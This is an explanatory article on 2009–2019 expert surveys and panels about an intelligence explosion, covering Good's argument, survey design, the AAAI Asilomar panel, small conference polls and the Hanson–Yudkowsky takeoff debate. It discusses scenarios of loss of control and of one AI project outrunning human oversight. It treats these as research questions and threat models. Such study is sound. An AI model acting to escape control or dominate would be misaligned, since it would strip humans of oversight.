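# Expert forecasts of an intelligence explosion in the 2010s: surveys, panels and how their answers changed

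## What an intelligence explosion is and how experts are asked about it

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to design better AI systems, which then do the same, so that AI progress becomes many times faster within a few years. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it ran far enough, it would produce superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

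The idea of an intelligence explosion is almost as old as the electronic computer. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that for decades people discussed it mainly in internet forums, popular books and workshops, while academics paid it little attention. Between 2009 and 2019, a professional society and several groups of researchers began to ask AI experts what they thought of it. Most of them also asked when machines would match people, which is a separate question, though the two sets of answers are easy to confuse.

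### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, dates Good's first version to 1959. It also records a near miss from 1949, when the mathematician John von Neumann described automata that build others "more complex and of higher potentialities" than themselves. The best-known version appeared in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As Chalmers quotes it and spells it out, the argument has four steps:

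1. People build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine is better at it than any person.
3. People were good enough designers to produce this machine. A better designer can therefore produce something better than it.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to whatever it designs.

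Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition appears in the longer extract in *Good 1964*, a blog post by flyingpenguin. Good declined to speculate about the later machines. In his summary of the 1965 paper, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

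Good had already described the same process in plainer terms in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage science would develop explosively, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed this would happen in 1978.

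The 1962 essay also contains two reasons why the loop might stall. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make progress on them.

The editor's note points to a gap in the argument, whose four steps don't specify how long anything takes. A machine could take a week or thirty years to design its successor and still satisfy them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures on the pace. Each improvement makes AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones come first, so later ones are harder to find. They thought the pace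 would probably be fast. Researchers in the same period built formal models to try to work out how the two pressures balance.

### Arrival and takeoff

Chalmers added timescales to the argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest.

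"Before long" is a claim about when roughly human-level AI will arrive, and "soon after" is a claim about takeoff, the period between that point and AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or a few years, and slow if it lasts decades. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. Yet he thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps to follow within years. If the journalist Darrach (1970) reported him correctly, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had earlier predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, and would reach genius level a few months after that.

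A researcher can expect human-level AI to arrive late but takeoff to be fast, or the reverse, as two invented examples show. Ana expects human-level AI in 2090 because she thinks it needs several discoveries nobody has made yet. She expects superintelligence in 2091, because she thinks computers will by then be so plentiful that the first human-level system could run as a million copies, all doing AI research. Ben expects human-level AI in 2035, from steady work on known methods. He doesn't expect superintelligence until 2075, because he thinks further gains will need forty years of slow experiments and factory building.

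Ana expects an intelligence explosion and Ben does not, yet Ben expects superintelligence sixteen years sooner. If a survey asked them only when superintelligence will arrive, Ben would seem more likely to believe in an explosion. Their answers also wouldn't reveal this disagreement if the survey asked only when human-level AI will arrive.

The combinations also matter in practice. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement from the AI company OpenAI, Altman arranged them in a two-by-two grid of early or late arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) and slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that many at the company thought early arrival with slow takeoff was the safest combination.

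### The questions on the form

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote three of the four standard questions for a survey in 2012 and 2013, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts, a research group, adapted them and added a question on technological speed-up in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents had to give:

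- The date of human-level AI. The surveys' term for this is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, and its definition differs between surveys. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts meant the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is a much higher bar.
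- The chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years.
- The chance that technology worldwide starts to improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within 2 years of HLMI and within 30 years.
- The chance of each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with the five adding up to 100%.

A person can consistently answer yes to either the superintelligence question or the speed-up question and no to the other. A million tireless machines of ordinary human ability might speed up technology tenfold without any of them being superintelligent. A superintelligence might also appear years before technology sped up, because laboratories and factories would need time to catch up. The 2016 wording makes the distinction less clear, because AI Impacts counted machines as "vastly better" than people if they were either vastly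 more capable or vastly cheaper, so vastly cheaper machines of human quality would qualify.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five probability bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%. This item comes closest to the definition of an intelligence explosion.

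The questions about superintelligence, speed-up and outcomes tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so even someone who thinks it is centuries away has to say what would follow. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, not forecasts for a calendar year. Suppose a respondent gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, whenever it comes. Multiplying the two gives 37.5%, which is the lowest probability this person can consistently give to superintelligence by 2080, since HLMI that arrived after 2050 could also lead to it by then. For the date question, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out some of Chalmers's defeaters.

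### Two ways to ask for a date

A person's belief about when an event will happen can be drawn as a rising curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Questionnaires ask for points on this curve in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents see three probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and fill in a year for each. In the fixed-years framing, they see three horizons, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and fill in a probability for each. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the main paper on the 2016 survey, point out that the framings are logically equivalent, since both ask about the same curve. If Ana gives 2090 as her 50% year, then to be consistent she must also answer 50% when asked for the probability by 2090.

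Actual respondents are less consistent and give later dates under the fixed-years framing than under the fixed-probabilities framing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter in a 2019 survey. Nobody has established which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues used both and averaged the results.

They also combined the three points from each person into one result for the group. For each respondent they fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that starts at zero in the present and can trail off far into the future. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually cannot pass through all three points, so they chose the one with the smallest total squared error. Then they averaged the heights of everyone's curves in each year. The averaged curve is the aggregate forecast, and its 50% date is the year in which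 it crosses 50%.

An average of this kind can describe an opinion that nobody holds. If half the respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive in exactly 20 years, and the other half are certain that it will take at least 200, the averaged curve jumps to 50% after 20 years and stays there for the next 180. A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", but left those answers out of their averages.

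### Median, mean and spread

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so a few extreme replies barely move it. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, and extreme replies can change it a lot. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be centuries later than the median but at most 28 years earlier. The median therefore describes the typical respondent here, while the mean mostly reflects how late the latest answers were.

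When experts estimate probabilities, the mean can give useful information that the median leaves out. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. One respondent in ten put the chance at 25% or more. If that tenth had all answered 6%, the mean would have been lower but the median would have been the same.

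Neither figure shows how much people disagree. A common measure of that is the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. In 2016 the median chance of an explosive technological speed-up within two years of HLMI was 20%, and Grace and colleagues reported an interquartile range of 5% to 50%.

Graphs of an aggregate forecast often include a shaded confidence band, which shows how precisely the survey has estimated the group's average, not how much respondents disagree. The band narrows as more people respond. The band for HLMI was narrower in the 2023 survey than the year before, but the survey paper cautions that this came from the larger sample and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

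### Panels and surveys

A panel is a small, chosen group that discusses a subject and then issues a joint text. The main example on this topic is the panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, convened in 2008. The panel's web page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists 25 participants, including the chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. The participants talked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar in February 2009. That August the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

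The interim report describes the group's views in phrases such as "overall skepticism" and "some panelists recommended". It contains no vote and no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "some" means two people or ten.

A survey collects each expert's answer separately. Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people and got 170 responses to a form that took a few minutes. The results of a survey show disagreement, including a single respondent's choice of a year in the distant future, but mostly not the reasons for it, since hardly anyone has to defend a number. Panel members can ask each other what "intelligence explosion" means and change their minds when they hear the reply, though a text written on behalf of the whole panel tends to omit the sharper disagreements.

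Selection affects both panels and surveys. Whoever convenes a panel picks its members. A survey usually starts from a longer list that depends less on personal choice, but most people on it do not reply, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't. Statisticians call this distortion non-response bias.

Survey researchers also use "panel" to mean a group of people surveyed more than once. The "panel sample" in *Forecasting AI Progress* consists of people who filled in questionnaires in both 2016 and 2019. They did not deliberate together or issue a joint text.

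## 2008–2011: a sceptical panel and the first small polls

Computer scientists had answered polls about human-level AI before the AAAI panel met, most notably in 1972 and 2006. Their answers are a useful baseline for the panel's views and for two small polls taken at specialist meetings in 2009 and 2011.

### Polls from 1972 and 2006

Donald Michie led early research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. His *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show "intelligence at adult human level", apparently by choosing between 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages, but the figures total only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, one person chose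 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50.

The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that this was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. The coarse answer options may explain part of the difference, since someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50.

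The 1972 poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie didn't report any question about how quickly machines would improve after reaching human level.

The 2006 answers come from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that launched AI as a field. Participants voted with wireless handsets on dozens of multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers didn't publish the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of the votes:

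| The earliest that... | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% | 41% | 41% | 123 |
| we understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 49% | 29% | 21% | 89 |
| we understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 46% | 40% | 14% | 110 |

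Later writers usually quote only the first vote, in which 82% chose either "never" or more than 50 years. Its wording echoes the proposal for the original Dartmouth project, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". "Every aspect" is a demanding standard, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters may have taken it to include consciousness. He also suggested that many of the voters were probably students.

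The other two votes support the point about wording. They were about understanding the brain rather than building the machine, so somewhat earlier dates make sense. But the share answering "never" was also at most half as large. Some voters apparently thought that people would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would always lack some part of human intelligence. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how many thought a machine could never do most human jobs.

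### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel while he was president of AAAI. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that AI scientists would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will suddenly ascend to heaven.

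The brief that Horvitz and Selman worked from mentions Good's intelligence explosion by name, as well as Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a "singularity", when people create machines smarter than themselves and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. The panel was to consider the "nature and timing of potential AI successes" and respond to concerns about loss of control. Its members were established AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. Neither Vinge nor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, was a member.

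The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on pace, concerns and control, which dealt with the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's subgroup looked at nearer-term problems such as protecting privacy, building systems that can explain their reasoning, and dealing with criminals who might build malware that learns. David Waltz's subgroup considered ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

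The chairs chose Asilomar, in California, for the February 2009 meeting partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. But in their interim report, Horvitz and Selman stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists had met during a moratorium on research to deal urgently with a new and fast-moving technique, whereas AI was a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" whose own scientists called the pace somewhat disappointing.

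On the intelligence explosion, the report's position has four parts:

- There was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.
- Panelists nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do.
- Some of them recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence.
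- The subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation, and they attached no probability to "low likelihood". Their remark about disappointing progress is the closest they came to giving a reason, but it mainly concerns when human-level AI will arrive. Good's argument is about what happens once machines do the research, and slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence about that. The newspaper's account of the meeting also emphasises timing. Panelists agreed that AI was a long way from Hal, the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences".

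It is also unclear which claim the panelists doubted. The interim report describes an intelligence explosion as the possibility that "computers one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". This definition covers recursive self-improvement at any speed, and some panelists rightly asked for a better one. One panelist might have been sceptical because such computers seemed centuries away, another because each round of improvement would be harder than the last, and a third because the process would take decades. The first would have expressed no view on takeoff, while the third would have accepted self-improvement and rejected only the explosion.

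The panel's "overall skepticism" also left room for disagreement. Barbara Grosz, a panel member, later chaired the standing committee of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that Horvitz traced back to the panel in *Reflections and Framing* (2014). Her 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed among the panel's findings "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption and loss of control. They also listed the chance that technical surprises, such as deep learning, might cause a jump in capabilities. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, went on to drive most of the field's progress. The interim report mentions neither the differences nor deep learning, so the slides may partly reflect hindsight. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman also later described the mood as one of careful study without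 urgency, then noted how much opinion had changed since.

AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report and to slides from a briefing, but to no final report. In 2012, a book on the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report with two commentaries. One of these, by the AI researcher Itamar Arel, was the fullest published objection to the panel's view. Arel argued that the view reflected the field's frustration at its lack of a breakthrough, and that researchers who had never seen one came to think of AI as the narrow systems they already had. He thought a breakthrough might well come fairly soon, probably with inspiration from neuroscience, and gave deep learning as an example of what such inspiration had already produced.

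Arel offered no probability either, and the people he diagnosed as frustrated could still be right. His better point was that researchers should assume human-level AI is plausible and ask what would follow, instead of debating whether it is coming. For example, they could ask how long people would have before they could no longer control its development. An expert who thinks human-level AI is very distant can still answer that question, but the panel's report did not. Arel warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

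In the other commentary, Vinge listed points on which he agreed with the panel, above all the importance of better collaboration between people and machines.

### Polls at AGI-09 and in Oxford

A few weeks after the Asilomar meeting, a very different group of researchers met in Washington for AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel questioned 21 of the participants for *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the rest worked at companies or independent research organisations. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research.

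On the form, participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), doing as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and becoming superhuman. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they gave a best guess for each, which the pollsters treated as the date by which it was 50% likely, and also gave dates for several other probabilities.

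The second poll took place in January 2011 at a conference on machine intelligence held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can substitute for people "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates from the two polls were:

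| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade exam (AGI-09) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test (AGI-09) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality research (AGI-09) | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Human-level machine intelligence (Oxford) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In Oxford the middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, the latest was 3050, and two people thought human-level machine intelligence impossible. The Oxford group seems more cautious than the AGI-09 group, but it was also asked about a milestone harder to reach than passing a Turing test. Some AGI-09 participants asked which version of the Turing test was intended, and the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

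Of the two, only AGI-09 included a question about when superhuman AI would arrive. Respondents agreed that it would come last or at the same time as another milestone. According to destinyland's summary of the published chart on the news site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, seven of the 21 respondents expected Nobel-quality AI within 20 years, and five expected superhuman AI in the same period. These five could have had in mind a gap of one year or fifteen between the two milestones, so their answers don't amount to a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Elhefnawy (2010), in a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, observed that "never" was an especially common answer for superhuman AI.

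Two other results from AGI-09 bear indirectly on takeoff. Some respondents thought Nobel-quality research might be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because passing as human would require it to imitate human failings and hide its own strengths. If so, AI could begin to speed up AI research before it could pass the test. Respondents also expected little benefit from massive funding. When they imagined $100 billion a year for the field (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many believed progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and one argued that new tools need time to mature even in a crash programme. If that is right, adding many ordinary artificial researchers might not speed up progress much either, though adding brilliant ones still could.

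Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents what milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years, but did not ask how fast machines would go beyond the human level. Many named the emulation of an animal's brain or the intelligence of a child. One wrote "An AI that is a human level AI researcher", and another's list included artificial computer scientists that develop useful new algorithms. These two seem to have thought that automated AI research would come before human-level AI and lead to it quickly.

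Both polls asked about risk. Respondents at AGI-09 estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Their answers varied widely. Four of the 21 put the chance above 60% whoever built it, and most thought the builder made a difference. In Oxford, respondents divided 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave most weight to the two extremes. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave high probabilities to both extremes, so the pattern did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists.

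The Oxford form also included one short-term question, whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance, and it won. However, one quiz match is almost no evidence of how well anyone can forecast 2050.

### How selection shaped the answers

Only 23 of 123 voters at AI@50 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, by 2056. By Elhefnawy's count, 15 of the 21 respondents at AGI-09 expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. Goertzel and colleagues generously described the two sets of results as broadly in agreement, because in both a significant number of informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. In a poll at another AGI conference in August 2011, nearly half of the 60 participants expected artificial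 general intelligence before 2030, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, compared with the 7% of AI@50 voters who had chosen a date up to about 2031.

People who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about building it. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 100 of them expect human-level AI by 2050. If 30 of those 100 attend the conference and only 9 of the other 900 do, then 30 of the 39 attendees, or 77%, expect it by 2050, compared with 10% of the field. This difference would appear even if every attendee answered the survey and nobody exaggerated or changed their mind.

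Horvitz's choice of panelists may have made the panel more sceptical. A professional society looking for leading AI scientists will mostly find people who built their careers on narrower problems and have often seen grand predictions about AI fail. The panel had no committed advocate of the intelligence explosion, so its members may have heard the case for it only in summary.

None of this settles which group was right. The AGI researchers had spent more time on the question than most of their colleagues, and the average respondent in Oxford reported an interest close to sustained study. Such people may be both better informed about the subject and more inclined to believe in it. Sandberg and Bostrom called their own sample "an already self-selected group" and said its results needed a large grain of salt. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version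 of the AGI-09 study, concluded only that human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration.

Differences between the questions explain part of the gap. A voter at AI@50 who gave human-level AI a 40% chance by 2056 and a 50% chance by 2065 would have had to press "more than 50 years". On the Oxford form, the same person would have written 2065, well within the middle half of the answers there. The AI@50 standard was also the strictest, and a less strict one would probably have moved some of its "never" votes. But wording alone is unlikely to have turned 7% into nearly half. Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of who was asked required putting the same question to several groups, as Müller and Bostrom did in 2012 and 2013.

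## 2008–2014: the arguments over how fast self-improvement could go

The AAAI panel and the small polls recorded experts' beliefs about an intelligence explosion but hardly any of their reasons. A few writers argued about it at length in the same years. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it on a blog in late 2008. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means a very fast takeoff. Chalmers's paper followed in 2010, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

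Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about takeoff than about when human-level AI would arrive. In a summary of their positions, Hanson wrote that both thought machine intelligence would probably appear within a century. He put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

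### Where Good's argument could fail

Chalmers defended each premise of the argument separately. He expected human-level AI because the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and because engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce human-level intelligence faster than evolution did. He argued that AI would surpass people soon afterwards only if it came from an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve. Most programs and learning algorithms are extendible, but brain emulation may not be, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a cleverer one. Emulated researchers on fast computers might still find a better method.

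The step to superintelligence assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, ability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%.

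Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected 10% gains to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He pointed out that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. However, one inventor is weak evidence for a general rate of return. Chalmers added that even if intelligence rose only a little, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

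He also considered whether an AI that kept getting better at programming would get better at other things people care about, such as science or making peace. He suspected that enough abilities would improve together. He thought the most likely reason an explosion would not happen was that people or machines would choose not to cause it. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff generally agreed that their government would not try to prevent human-level AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

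The proportionality thesis got little attention at the time. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis.

### A simple model of takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much extra ability an AI would gain by using its existing ability to improve itself further. He set aside claims that an explosion is impossible in principle, for instance because of Gödel's theorem in logic, and referred readers to Chalmers and to a survey paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), for replies to them.

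Bostrom expressed the problem as a relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of that chapter, defines optimization power as the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance as the system's resistance to improvement. People supply all the effort at first, but the system can supply more of it as it improves, which creates the feedback. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate on his scale, though most people would call it fast.

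A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the AI's ability, k sets the initial pace, and p determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Let I start at 1 and let k be 0.1 per year, so that ability initially grows at 10% a year. The results for three values of p are:

| p | Ability after t years | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
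|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | no finite value |

With p = 0.5, ability quadruples in 20 years, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p = 1, it doubles about every 7 years, like an economy with steady growth. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so ability becomes infinite at year 10. No real machine could become infinitely capable, so some physical limit or shortage would make the equation stop applying before then.

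In terms of Bostrom's relation, if the AI does all the work and its optimization power equals its ability, p = 1 means that recalcitrance stays constant. With p = 0.5, recalcitrance doubles each time ability quadruples. With p = 2, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, so recalcitrance halves each time ability doubles.

A p of 2 can also arise with constant recalcitrance, if effort grows more than in proportion to ability. Chalmers quoted a 1996 example from Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles for every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Progress speeds up both because it builds on earlier progress and because the researchers think faster.

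The speed of takeoff depends on both k and p. If p is 1 and k is 1 per year, ability doubles roughly every eight months, which most people would call explosive. If p is 1.1 and k is 0.1, ability becomes infinite in theory, but only after 100 years. So a p above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff.

The equation has no terms for human researchers, rival projects, deliberate slowdowns or the time it takes to build factories. It also treats p as fixed, although returns could be high at first and fall later. The value of p also depends on how ability is measured. Chalmers warned that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Exponential growth on an ordinary scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

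Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff was more likely than a slower one, but a participant in *Superintelligence 6* found the case weak. An AI might have large stocks of hardware and written knowledge to use, which was one reason to expect low recalcitrance. The participant objected that the AI could use these only once and that people had probably used them up already. On this reading, Bostrom's case depended on a huge rise in optimization power, as people became interested in the project and the AI then took over the work.

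### Many small innovations or one runaway project

Hanson's main objection was about who would do the improving. He asked readers of the blog to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to develop tools for improving its other tools, and to keep the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

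Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century long before most people did, but its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he made the same point about innovation in general and added that, judging by citations, no academic field advances mainly through a few giant leaps.

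If AI improves in this way, one project can pull far ahead only by making thousands of improvements faster than everyone else combined. Its rivals can also copy it. Hanson thought this was why farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, which seems to have left no trace of any competing form. Yudkowsky, setting out the same scenario, added that innovations could also spread because a project may gain more by selling one to many other AI projects than by keeping it secret.

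Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked a tight feedback loop. The tools helped people but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could use its gains directly to make its own mind faster or better designed. Yudkowsky also considered how easily advances could be copied. He argued that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3% because China could easily import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that were making early humans smarter, so they fell further behind. He expected AI projects to be more like humans and chimpanzees, since their designs were too different to exchange parts. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing code, and this made him take Hanson's scenario more seriously.

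Engelbart's tools couldn't do research on their own, so his failure is weak evidence about machines that can. The point about copying is harder to answer, because other projects may be able to copy even very rapid self-improvement if they can see how it works.

"Slow takeoff" is a slightly misleading name for Hanson's view. He saw the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as a series of jumps to faster growth. He projected another jump from these that would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month, compared with about every 15 years today. He thought software emulations of human brains would probably come before hand-written AI. A respondent who agreed with him would answer yes to the surveys' question about a tenfold technological speed-up but reject the idea that one machine could take over the world.

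### Diminishing returns

An AI might also run out of easy improvements, which Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle". Researchers tend to find the easy solutions first, and many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. For example, a chess program needs several times more computing power to search each additional move ahead, and its rating rises only in line with the depth of its search.

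The record of science supports this worry. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky strongly doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He also cited the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate that one measure of US productivity growth had fallen from 0.75% to 0.25% a year. If science needs ever more researchers to keep the same pace, adding millions of artificial ones might speed it up only temporarily.

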